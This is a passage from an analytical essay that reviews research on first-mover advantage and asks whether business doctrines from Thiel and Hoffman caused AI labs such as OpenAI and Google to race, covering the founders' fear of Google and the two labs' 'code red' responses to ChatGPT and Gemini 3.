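Pioneers had the largest market shares in PIMS, which is odd if followers have such benefits. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, of the University of Southern California, doubted the data because PIMS covered only surviving businesses and relied on one employee in each to report whether the business had been "one of the pioneers". Of these employees, 52% said yes.

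Data of this kind suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose ten markets each had one pioneer. Thirty years later, five of the pioneers are gone and the other five each have 20% of their market. The average share for all ten is 10%, but a survey can reach only the survivors, whose average is 20%. Now suppose the leading companies in the other five markets, each with a 40% share, wrongly say in the survey that they were pioneers, and the real pioneers are no longer there to contradict them. The average share of the supposed pioneers rises to 30%, three times the true figure.

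Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to avoid both errors by reading what people had written while each market was developing. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books. The method can give surprising results. In the 1960s, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

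The study covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories. The main results come from only 36 of these categories, because too little information was available on very old products such as soap and flour. Golder and Tellis defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling in that category under its original brand name.

By that definition 17 of the 36 pioneers, or 47%, had failed. The average pioneer had 10% of its market, counting failures as zero, and the average survivor had 19%. Only four pioneers (11%) still led: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, Bell in telephones and RCA in color television. Pioneers of durable goods failed more than twice as often as pioneers of things like detergent and soft drinks, which Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change. In categories that began after the Second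 World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years.

Many companies that people remember as pioneers were followers. Chux was selling disposable diapers in 1950, 11 years before Pampers. Trommer's Red Letter, a light beer from Brooklyn, came out 14 years before Miller Lite. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007), which describes a series of experiments, argues that people's culture supplies them with examples in which moving first is an advantage. Mistaking followers for pioneers may help sustain this belief, because a follower's success would be wrongly credited to moving first.

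Golder and Tellis also looked at early leaders, the companies with the largest share while a market was first growing quickly. On average, these companies entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in the postwar categories. Only 8% had failed, 53% still led, and their average share was 28%. That share is close to the PIMS figure for pioneers, so Golder and Tellis suspect that the surveys mistook early leaders for pioneers. They attribute the early leaders' success to a willingness to commit large resources to building the market.

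The comparison favors early leaders, because a company must have succeeded to count as one, whereas the pioneers include all the failures. A company that followed Chux into diapers and went bankrupt before Pampers took off would be in neither group. The study therefore shows that pioneers often fail, but not that waiting improves a company's chances.

Lieberman and Montgomery object to how Golder and Tellis drew the boundaries of markets. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower in copying machines, because 3M's Thermofax was on sale nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery regard plain-paper copying as a separate market, with Xerox as its pioneer. Golder and Tellis have a good reason to prefer broad categories, since with narrow enough ones every successful company was first at something, and no evidence could count against the claim that pioneers do better. But customers did treat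 a plain-paper copier as a very different product, so neither boundary is obviously right.

### Why another study found that pioneers survive

Robinson and Min (2002) compared pioneers with ordinary followers, which Golder and Tellis had not done. They used the *Thomas Register*, a national directory of American manufacturers, to find industrial goods markets that started in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. In each market, they identified the first company to enter and the companies that entered in the year it first faced competition, which gave them 167 pioneers and 267 early followers. After five years, 87% of the pioneers and 70% of the early followers were still in the market. After ten years, 66% of the pioneers and 48% of the early followers remained.

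Part of the pioneers' lead came from the time they had the market to themselves, when survival is easier. Counting the ten years from the first rival's arrival shrinks the gap from 18 percentage points to 7. Followers did best when they entered about two years after the pioneer, apparently because this gave them time to learn something before the pioneer became too established.

These results contradict Golder and Tellis much less than they appear to. A pioneer survival rate of 66% after ten years is compatible with a rate of 53% over periods that sometimes exceeded a century. The groups of followers also differ, because Robinson and Min included those that failed.

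The kind of market matters too. The *Thomas Register* divides products finely, with 128 categories for lights alone, so many of its new markets were for products only slightly different from ones buyers already understood. Golder and Tellis studied consumer products, many of which, like the microwave oven, were unfamiliar when they appeared. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a dissertation that Robinson supervised, tested whether a product's novelty affects pioneers' survival. Among industrial goods that were only incrementally new, 184 pioneers had significantly higher survival rates than 298 early followers. Among really new products, the survival rates of 55 pioneers were no better than those of 101 early followers.

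Robinson and Min's method also missed most markets that started and quickly collapsed. Leaving out the pioneers that failed in those markets makes pioneering look safer than it is. Still, their study is strong evidence against the view that followers generally do better. A company that makes a modest advance in an industrial product has little reason to let a rival go first.

### Market share and profit

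Most companies want profit, and survival and market share are both poor measures of it. Market share in particular overstates how well pioneers do, because the first company in a market starts with all of it and may keep a large part for years while earning less than its rivals.

VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, compared earlier statistical tests to see whether their methods had affected their results. Tests that measured market share were much more likely to find a first-mover advantage than tests that measured something else, such as profit or survival. Tests that ignored how strong the competing companies were, and tests that drew on individually chosen industries, were also much more likely to find one. The data suggested that tests using none of these disputed methods would find an advantage no more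 often than by chance.

VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence, however, that leaving out failed companies affected a test's findings. This seems to conflict with Golder and Tellis's view that survivorship explained about half of the difference between their average share and the older ones. Both can be right if survivorship bias mostly exaggerates an advantage that already exists. For example, a test that put the pioneer's lead at 20 points when it was really 10 would still correctly show an advantage.

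Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, examined profit directly and found that pioneers earned more than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and less after that. Pioneers kept their usual advantage with customers, but their higher costs more than offset it. Patents, a strong market position, and customers who learned little about the alternatives helped pioneers stay ahead, and a pioneer with all three could keep its profit advantage.

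Despite the later disadvantage, a pioneer could easily gain overall from going first if its early advantage was large, because investors value early money more. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the first 13 years of a steady income that continues forever account for about 71% of its value. However, Boulding and Christen used PIMS data, in which the "pioneers" were surviving businesses that classified themselves as pioneers, so the true early advantage may be smaller or shorter.

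A pioneer's success may also have little to do with timing. Samsung was repeatedly the first to sell new generations of memory chips, and used the high profits from each to develop the next. Its skill and money made it possible to be first, so researchers cannot separate the effect of being early from the effect of those advantages by simply comparing early and late companies.

Washington State used a lottery to license marijuana shops, so chance decided the order in which retailers entered each local market. The pioneers were therefore not systematically better companies to begin with. *Three Essays on Entry Timing* uses these data and finds that pioneers were more likely to have an advantage where rivalry was more intense. This is some of the cleanest evidence that timing itself can matter, though a shop with a local licence is very different from a company that has to invent its product.

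### How fast the market and the technology move

By the 2000s, researchers had largely moved from asking whether first movers have an advantage in general to asking when they do. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued that it depends on two conditions, how fast the market develops and how fast the technology does. They presented the idea to managers in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2005 and developed it for scholars in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (2007). Combining the two conditions gives four situations.

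| | Technology changes slowly | Technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Market grows slowly** | A lasting advantage is very likely, though it takes time to build | The pioneer is unlikely to gain an advantage, even a brief one |
| **Market grows quickly** | An early advantage is very likely, and it can last if the pioneer has the resources to expand | The pioneer may gain a brief advantage, but is very unlikely to keep it |

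When the market and the technology both move slowly, the pioneer has time to become well known and to match any improvement a rival introduces. Cayenne Consulting gives Scotch tape as an example. In a fast-growing market with stable technology, the pioneer's product stays up to date, but new customers arrive faster than a small company can serve them. Coca-Cola roughly fits this case, since it needed bottling and distribution on a huge scale much more than a new drink.

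When technology moves quickly but the market moves slowly, the pioneer has to keep developing new versions before it has enough customers to pay for them. Ampex was selling video recorders in 1963, but the company that led the market decades later had entered in 1977. When both move quickly, followers can bring newer technology to customers who have never bought from the pioneer. MITS sold the first personal computers in 1975 and was soon forgotten, while IBM entered six years later and took the lead. Frontier AI also seems to combine fast-moving technology with a fast-moving market.

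*The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Pablo Maicas, 2016) studied European mobile operators as the industry moved from 2G, the first widely used digital networks, to 3G, which made mobile internet practical. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the 2G pioneers lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived. Earlier work by Gomez and Maicas found that switching costs helped explain why early entrants had an advantage in European telecommunications. 3G may have weakened that protection, since customers who wanted it needed a new phone anyway and had a reason to compare operators.

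According to *Entry-timing strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013), one of the more regular findings in the field is that rapid technological change makes an early lead hard to keep. The paper's evidence includes a study of security software, a turbulent industry in which Giarratana and Fosfuri found no first-mover advantage. The paper also cites a study of hard disks by Franco and colleagues, which suggests that a pioneer's own ability matters as much as its surroundings. Entering early helped only companies with strong technology. Pioneers with weak technology had lower survival rates than any other group, including companies with weak technology that entered late.

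The evidence on market growth is more mixed. Cui and Lui studied 4,480 firms in China and found that pioneers in fast-growing industries had larger market shares, but not higher profits. Market share may again be making pioneers look better than they are. The matrix also requires a forecast, which is a harder problem for managers. Ampex could not have known in 1963 how long households would take to want a video recorder, and a company that misjudges the pace will get the wrong advice.

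### A test of blitzscaling

Hoffman advises companies to be first to scale, not first to enter, so the failures of pioneers do not directly contradict his advice. In *When do startups scale?* (2024), Saerom Lee and J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School tested whether growing early helps, using 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 startups founded in the United States after 2010. Because companies do not announce when they begin to scale, Lee and Kim used the date a startup first advertised for a manager or a salesperson. They reasoned that companies usually hire such people once they stop working out what to sell and start trying to sell more of it.

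Lee and Kim expected early scaling to reduce a startup's risk of being copied, because imitators would have less time, but to increase its risk of committing to a wrong idea. The second risk turned out to be larger. The average startup waited four years to scale. Those that scaled within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Lee and Kim found no evidence that the early scalers made up for this by being acquired or going public more often.

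The early scalers were also less likely to run A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. This supports Lee and Kim's explanation that early scalers stopped experimenting too soon. Two other findings are especially hard to reconcile with blitzscaling. Early scaling was more strongly linked to failure among platform companies, which connect groups of users and are the examples its advocates favor. And startups that entered a market with no competitors tended to scale later than others, according to the Strategic Management Society's summary, although fear of imitation should have made them hurry.

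The study did not randomly assign startups to scale early, so founders or investors who like to rush may account for part of the difference. Lee ran a startup that collapsed after following its investors' advice to move fast. The study is also a better test of "grow at all costs" than of Hoffman and Yeh's book, since they could reply that few companies meet their conditions for blitzscaling within a year of their founding.

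Venture funds make most of their money from a few enormous successes, so an investor could rationally accept a higher failure rate in return for a slightly better chance of owning a stake in the next Facebook. Counting exits does not settle whether early scaling improves that chance. The argument is also much weaker for a founder with one company than for an investor with fifty. Lee accepts that fast growth may make sense where a company can succeed only by monopolizing its market, but doubts that many businesses are like that.

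### Lieberman's verdict

In 2026, Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well." This is harsher than Robinson and Min's results for industrial goods justify. Lieberman distrusts favorable results because failed pioneers go missing from the data, a problem he considers unsolved. He does think that being first is better in some circumstances, and that luck matters more than researchers like to admit.

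Lieberman's advice depends on the size of the company. A very large company should probably be a fast follower, because it has the money and experience to enter quickly once someone else has paid to create the market. A small startup lacks those resources, so he thinks its only good option is to pioneer a market, or at least a niche within one, even though pioneering did not save most of the dot-coms.

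## How the doctrines reached AI labs, and whether they cause racing

The record of other industries gives AI lab leaders no general reason to hurry. The doctrines could still explain why they hurry, if they absorbed the popular lesson about being first and never checked it. The connection is easiest to trace at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, has known both Thiel and Hoffman for years. Christensen's ideas and those of Kim and Mauborgne probably reached the labs through books and conversation, as they did the rest of the business world.

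### Altman's teachers

Altman learned about start-ups from Y Combinator, an investment company that gives very young businesses a little money and a lot of advice. His start-up, Loopt, was the first it funded. In an interview with Hoffman (Y Combinator, 2018), Altman recalled setting up an investment fund after Loopt's sale, partly with outsiders' money. According to Tad Friend's 2016 profile of Altman in the *New Yorker*, the fund raised $21 million, including a large check from Thiel.

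Altman took over Y Combinator in 2014 and that autumn organized a Stanford course on starting a company, where Thiel lectured. The following March he made Thiel a part-time partner, although Y Combinator generally kept out people involved with other investment firms. In the announcement, *Welcome Peter* (2015), Altman named Thiel and Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, as the two people who had taught him most about investing in start-ups. The partnership had ended by November 2017 (Morris, *Y Combinator Has Quietly Cut Ties With Peter Thiel*, 2017), but Altman and Thiel remained friends. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), the two had dinner in November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman, and Thiel warned him about the influence of AI safety thinkers on his staff.

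Thiel's vocabulary also entered Y Combinator's official advice. In *Startup Playbook*, published in November 2015, a month before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that Y Combinator asks how a company could one day become a monopoly, and he credited the term to Thiel. This is direct evidence of Thiel's influence. But although Altman adopted monopoly as a goal, he told founders in the same playbook to ignore their competitors almost all the time, and to worry about one only when it was beating them with a real product.

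The lecture could have taught a student either patience or haste. In Coconote's transcript, *Peter Thiel on Strategy and Competition*, Thiel complains that Silicon Valley overvalues growth rates and undervalues durability. But he also says that if customers adopt a product too slowly, rivals will have time to enter even a small market. When a student asks about testing ideas on customers, he answers that founders who take long enough to find out what people want have often missed their chance.

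Thiel also talked about disk drives, the industry Christensen had studied. In the 1980s a company could build the best drive in the world and lose its lead to a better drive two years later. This benefited consumers enormously but not the founders. Thiel thought a founder could escape this by making a breakthrough that nobody would surpass for a long time, or by improving the product so quickly that "no one can ever catch up". Frontier labs replace their models even faster than drive makers replaced their drives, so a lab leader who took the lecture seriously would either avoid the business or try very hard to become the company nobody catches. Thiel didn't say in the lecture which of these an AI lab should do.

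### Hoffman's money

Hoffman had invested in OpenAI and advised it since its founding in 2015, according to Dastin's *OpenAI's long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board*. He joined the board in March 2018, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Elon Musk, until then OpenAI's most important donor, stopped supporting it that year. Rivlin (2025), in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at "something magical"*, describes a panicky call from Altman, after which Hoffman promised another $10 million. In 2019 Hoffman led the first round of investment in OpenAI's new for-profit company.

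Hoffman's investment in OpenAI broke his own rules for blitzscaling, so it doesn't show that the doctrine had reached the company. His book, published a few months earlier, reserved blitzscaling for companies with an excellent product and a reliable way of reaching customers. Hoffman told Rivlin that OpenAI had neither a business plan nor a product plan, and that he was betting on it to do "something magical with AI". The investment agreement put OpenAI's charter before any obligation to make a profit and capped investors' returns at 100 times their money, a limit Rivlin considers too high to be a meaningful cap.

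Altman doesn't seem to have been eager to follow Hoffman's advice either. In the 2018 interview, Hoffman asked whether Altman should have spent more aggressively as Y Combinator grew. Altman said no. Y Combinator ran on very little capital, its finance chief yelled at people who could have booked a flight for $50 less, and Altman thought this frugality set a good example for start-ups.

Hoffman sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft while Microsoft was becoming OpenAI's largest investor. Fortune (2023) explained that such overlaps were legal because the relevant antitrust rule covered publicly traded corporations, not start-ups. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest. He had co-founded Inflection, which made a competing chatbot. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) reports that Altman insisted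 he leave. By then Hoffman had little control over what OpenAI did.

### Did OpenAI follow the advice?

The journalist Karen Hao makes the strongest case that the doctrines cause racing. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) presents Graham and Thiel as Altman's main mentors and picks out the disk-drive passage from the Stanford lecture, according to Wink's notes on the book. In Melchor Fernandez's summary, *"Empire of AI" by Karen Hao*, Altman took from Thiel the idea of building something ten times better than the alternatives and moving relentlessly fast, which turned OpenAI's mission into a winner-takes-all contest. Hao thinks this view made speed the top priority, ahead of safety and exploratory research, according to Tech-Now's *Karen Hao*.

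OpenAI's most important strategic choice was to build ever larger models, and Hao gives two reasons for it in IBM's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*. She says that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, believed a large enough neural network would develop humanlike intelligence if it had enough data, and that Altman saw scale as the fastest path to dominance. Sutskever would have wanted larger models even if Altman had never heard of Thiel, but he would have had more trouble paying for them. Altman's beliefs may therefore have mattered most when OpenAI was raising money.

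Altman denies that OpenAI followed the usual start-up advice. It "went against all of the YC advice", he said in an interview reported in *Sam Altman lists the startup rules ChatGPT maker OpenAI broke* (Mollman, 2023). OpenAI took four and a half years to launch a product and had no idea who its customers would be. A start-up is supposed to begin with a problem, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he and his colleagues had spent a couple of months listing things their technology might be good for. The slow launch and the search for a use are both unusual for a company in a hurry to be first to market.

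But most of the advice that OpenAI ignored was Graham's. At Stanford, Thiel said he was skeptical of building companies through small experiments and customer feedback. He preferred big leaps, and he admired companies that assembled many complicated parts at great expense, such as Musk's Tesla and SpaceX. OpenAI is much more like those companies than like a typical Y Combinator start-up. It did go against Thiel's advice never to start with an enormous market. So Altman either took what suited him from Thiel or reached similar conclusions on his own.

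### The other labs

Anthropic's seven founders all once worked at OpenAI, as American Affairs' *Between Hype and History* notes. Most had been researchers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, trained as a physicist. None needed business doctrines to believe that AI would become very powerful. But Anthropic can't serve as an independent test of whether the doctrines cause racing, because its founders could have picked up OpenAI's view of the race while working there.

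Thiel was one of the first investors in DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010. He also sat on the board of Facebook, now Meta, until 2022. Musk, who founded xAI, the maker of Grok, worked with Thiel and Hoffman at PayPal. Almost every leading Western lab therefore has some connection to Thiel, so the connection does little to explain why some labs moved faster than others. DeepMind had money from Thiel years before OpenAI existed, yet it had not released a chatbot to the public when ChatGPT appeared.

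The founders of Meta and xAI may also have influenced the doctrines. Thiel built his theory partly from companies he had watched Mark Zuckerberg and Musk create, so neither founder needed the theory to know what to do. Zuckerberg said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that being late to superintelligence was the greater risk. That view is close to "be first or lose", and he may well have held something like it before *Zero to One* came out.

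DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, is the most useful comparison. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied engineering at Zhejiang University, made his money with a hedge fund and has no known tie to Thiel or Hoffman. He wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. But he told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the advantage companies get from keeping their technology secret is temporary, and DeepSeek lets anyone download its models for free. He evidently doesn't need to expect a monopoly to work on frontier AI.

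### How a theory changes what managers do

Personal ties show only that an idea could have reached someone. Management scholars have argued for decades about whether ideas of this kind change conduct. In *Bad Management Theories Are Destroying Good Management Practices* (2005), Sumantra Ghoshal of London Business School pointed out that a wrong theory about managers, unlike one about planets, can change how its subjects behave. If business schools teach that employees will cheat whenever they can, managers who believe it will watch their staff closely. The staff will resent this and stop doing anything out of goodwill, which will make the theory appear to be right.

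Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton described three ways this can happen in *Economics Language and Assumptions* (2005). Leaders design pay and contracts around the theory, people come to regard the behavior it predicts as normal, and its vocabulary affects how they understand their situation. An experiment by Varda Liberman and colleagues illustrates the effect of vocabulary. Students played a game in which each of two players could cooperate or take advantage of the other. With identical rules and payoffs, about two-thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the "Community Game", but only about a third did when they called it the "Wall Street Game".

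If lab leaders react as the students did, calling AI development a race could itself make them less willing to cooperate. A chief executive who expects rivals to cut corners will be tempted to do the same, and the rivals will then have a reason to hurry. But widespread belief that the first lab will keep the market can't make it true, because customers can still leave for a better or cheaper model. Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss raised a similar objection to Ferraro and his co-authors in 2009, arguing that reality limits how far a false theory can fulfil itself. In AI, though, that limit might take effect only after years of racing.

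The best measurements come from *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), in which Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire compared American and Danish companies that appointed a manager with a business degree to similar companies that did not. Within five years, wages fell by 6% in the American companies and 3% in the Danish ones, relative to the comparison group. Workers' share of the companies' income fell by 5 and 3 percentage points, respectively. Output, investment and employment did not grow faster in the companies that appointed these managers.

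Acemoglu, He and le Maire also tested whether companies that already wanted to cut wages were hiring business graduates to do it. They looked at appointments that followed a manager's death or retirement, which a company is less likely to have timed to suit its plans, and again found that wages fell. When foreign demand raised a company's exports, only managers without business degrees shared some of the gain with their workers. People who study business might also be less generous to begin with. To separate the effects of the education from the effects of who chose it, the researchers used the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of degree, and concluded that the education itself mattered.

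This is good evidence that people can learn a business practice, apply it for years and do real damage without making their companies more successful, but it is much weaker evidence about AI labs. Thousands of managers routinely set wages, so researchers can measure small differences, whereas perhaps a dozen people decide whether to build a frontier model. Hardly any of those people have business degrees. A lecture or a mentor's advice may affect someone less than years of coursework do, although advice from a billionaire mentor who is financing their first fund might affect them more.

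### Fear of Google

OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google, which gave them a reason to hurry that owed little to any business book. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page fell out that summer over whether AI endangered humanity, and Rivlin reports that the two stopped speaking.

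Musk told the same story under oath when the case came to trial in April 2026. He said that Google had the money, the computers and the talent, and that "There was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, answered that Musk really cared about winning the AI race with Google. Each side attacked the other's motives, but both described Google as the rival. Because the emails were written long before anyone sued, rivalry with Google is the best-documented explanation of why OpenAI began.

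The founders feared one another too. In September 2017, when Musk was demanding control of OpenAI, Sutskever wrote to him that he shared Musk's worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator. Sutskever was worried about who would rule the world, a larger concern than market share.

Fear of Google doesn't rule out the influence of doctrine, because a Google lead in AI is frightening only if the leader can stay ahead, as the doctrine assumes. Thiel had taught Altman's class that Google was the model of a lasting monopoly. But Musk and Altman could also see for themselves that Google had bought DeepMind and was hiring many of the best researchers.

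### Belief that the first AGI decides the future

Many people at the labs expect AGI soon and think that whoever has it first will have enormous power. There is fairly good evidence that they are sincere. In *The Scaling Era*, Dwarkesh Patel's book of interviews with lab leaders and researchers, forecasts for AGI ranged from 2025 to 2040, some interviewees declined to give one, and they disagreed about the risks. *Between Hype and History*, a review of the book, argues that people who were merely promoting their companies would have agreed with one another more. However, Patel interviewed mostly believers and left out prominent doubters such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

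Altman has also said that OpenAI aimed for AGI from the beginning, when doing so "seemed impossibly crazy" to the rest of the field (Ochtarcus, *How To Build The Future*). This suggests that he didn't adopt his belief in AGI to impress others, since people who do that don't usually choose a belief that makes them look foolish.

Expecting AGI soon leads to racing only when combined with the belief that a short lead will become permanent. Someone could expect AGI within five years and also expect several labs to reach it within months of one another, with no lasting benefit to the first. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes close to combining the two beliefs. It describes a coalition of democracies that builds powerful AI quickly, restricts its rivals' access to chips, and uses the lead to win over or outmatch authoritarian states. His reasoning is about military and political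 power, and it would be surprising if business doctrine mattered more to Anthropic than these concerns.

### Competition with China

Rivalry with China can't explain how the AI race started, although lab leaders often say that the United States must stay ahead of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017, when China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. OpenAI was then two years old and already thought it was racing Google.

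The article also accuses companies of promoting the story because it helped them. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones overtake them. Companies have used the rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them.

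China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and focuses on getting industries to use AI. Several Chinese chief executives want to build AGI, but they have far less to spend. The Chinese lab Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

None of this proves that American leaders are insincere, and Amodei's concern about China fits what he says about AI generally. But fear of China does little to explain why OpenAI would hurry to beat Anthropic, another American company. It better explains why governments have done so little to slow either company.

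### Money and overconfidence

The simplest explanation is that the people who run AI labs want to be rich. The trial produced frank evidence of this in Brockman's private notes from 2017, which Roytburg (2026) quotes in *Musk vs. Altman*. That September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Two months later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Brockman, however, was thinking about who would own OpenAI, not how fast it should work. Profit is also a poor explanation for the early years, because the founders set OpenAI up as a nonprofit with no shareholders. It is a better explanation after 2019, when the cost of computing forced OpenAI to look for investors who expected a return.

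Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains carelessness at AI labs without mentioning doctrine. Labs compete for market share, and a lab that caused a catastrophe could not pay for all the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Trout adds that founders of young, venture-backed companies tend to be overconfident. People who doubt that they can build AGI safely don't start companies to build it, so those who do are likely to be the people who most overrate their chances. They might race even without any influence from investors or business books. Nobody has solved this selection problem for founders, as Acemoglu, He and le Maire had to for business graduates.

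### Telling doctrine from incentive

One way to test whether the doctrines cause racing is to see whether labs without ties to them race just as hard. Many companies sped up after ChatGPT. Hao reports in *An Excerpt from Empire of AI* that when the Chinese search company Baidu set out to build its own version, employees using AI to discover drugs had to suspend their research and give up their chips. Baidu had an obvious commercial reason to respond, whether or not its managers had read about the doctrines.

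This favors incentives as the explanation of why companies follow a leader, but it is much weaker evidence about why the leader hurries. If a doctrine makes one lab hurry, that can give all the others a sound financial reason to hurry too, so the doctrine could have caused the race by influencing only OpenAI. Hao believes that events depended on OpenAI this much, and calls everything it did "the opposite of inevitable". Her view is hard to test because nobody can observe the years after 2015 without OpenAI. But DeepMind was already pursuing AGI, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so powerful language models would probably have arrived anyway, perhaps some years later and with less publicity.

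A better test is whether labs keep rushing out a product, such as an image generator, once it is clear that being first with it brings no commercial advantage. But a lab might do so because it thinks every product brings in data or money for the race to AGI, so researchers would need to look at products that clearly bring in neither.

Researchers could also use the wage study's method to examine what happens when a lab changes leaders. Meta nearly provided such a case in 2025, when it put Alexandr Wang, a start-up founder, in charge of AI work that LeCun, a university scientist, had long shaped. But Meta hired Wang because it had fallen behind, so it would have hurried under any leader. With so few frontier labs, almost every change of leader will have some complication like this.

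The Musk lawsuit made public some documents written before the decisions they discuss. The best-known emails and notes are about Google, money and who should control AGI. They don't appeal to Thiel's theory of monopoly or to blitzscaling, although people can act on an idea without saying where they got it. On this evidence, these doctrines were not why OpenAI was founded. They more plausibly affected how Altman described the potential rewards to investors once he needed billions of dollars.

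## What labs do when a rival moves first

The documents from the Musk lawsuit help explain why OpenAI's founders wanted to compete, but they contain little about how competition changes a lab's plans from month to month. Moments when a rival suddenly pulls ahead show this better, because outsiders can compare a lab's plans just before with its actions just after. Executives sometimes respond by declaring a "code red", an instruction to drop less important work and deal with the threat. Google's executives declared one after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and OpenAI's did the same in December 2025 after Google released Gemini 3.

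### Google after ChatGPT

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT, but let only a small number of people use it. About four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company would not yet let people mass-produce AI content without controls (Fortune, 2023). He did not think it would be "responsible for us to be the people driving that".

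ChatGPT looked like a new way to find information and therefore a threat to Google's $149 billion search business. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a code red and invited the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help respond. According to a *New York Times* article that Deccan Herald reprinted, a panel of senior executives met to discuss Google's plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut. The company intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

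The *Times* saw a slide presentation about these plans, in which Google set different safety standards for different products. For the chatbot version of search, its priorities included getting facts right and ensuring safety. For other products, it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Google also set up a fast-track process called "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check that its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products sooner. Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would take when releasing them.

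Google hurried most with Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. Managers told staff to work at "Bard speed". Victor reports in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that a legal review of a new feature could take a day, and that features that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. The *Times* had already reported in December 2022 that Google was reassigning people from several departments, including trust and safety, to develop and release AI products.

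In February 2023, a month before Google launched Bard, an employee called it "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Almost 7,000 people saw the message, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, overruled her own team's risk assessment shortly before the launch. The explanation was that she and a group of senior leaders had judged a "limited experimental launch" appropriate, with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

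Google's own slides establish that it set a lower bar for some products. The account of the risk assessment depends on Bloomberg's reporting, and the explanation offered in defense of the decision includes no denial that the assessment existed. Neither the slides nor the reporting proves that Bard hurt anyone.

Google's attitude to risk changed within weeks of ChatGPT's release, while its technology stayed much the same. This looks like racing, but Google also learned that millions of people wanted a chatbot badly enough to put up with its mistakes. It might have become bolder even if it had learned this from a free university experiment rather than a rival. Still, a university experiment would probably not have brought the founders back to help defend the search business.

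### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Three years later the companies had changed places. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on several tests. On December 1, Altman told employees in a memo, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," according to Fortune (2025). He called for a "surge" to improve it, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

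*Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) gives the fullest account. It cites someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking, who said Altman sees a new competitive threat as something like a pandemic, which a company must fight before any competitor gains much traction. It also quotes Altman as saying, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." The remark resembles the popular doctrine that a company must keep its rivals out, but responding to Gemini 3 was consistent with Altman's own 2015 playbook, which told founders to ignore a competitor until it was beating them with a real product, as Gemini 3 was.

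OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1, and a new image generator on December 16. It planned for the code red to last eight weeks. In the meantime it postponed advertising, more online shopping and some work on AI agents, although it had been counting on several of these for revenue. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman also paused work on AGI and on the Sora video app.

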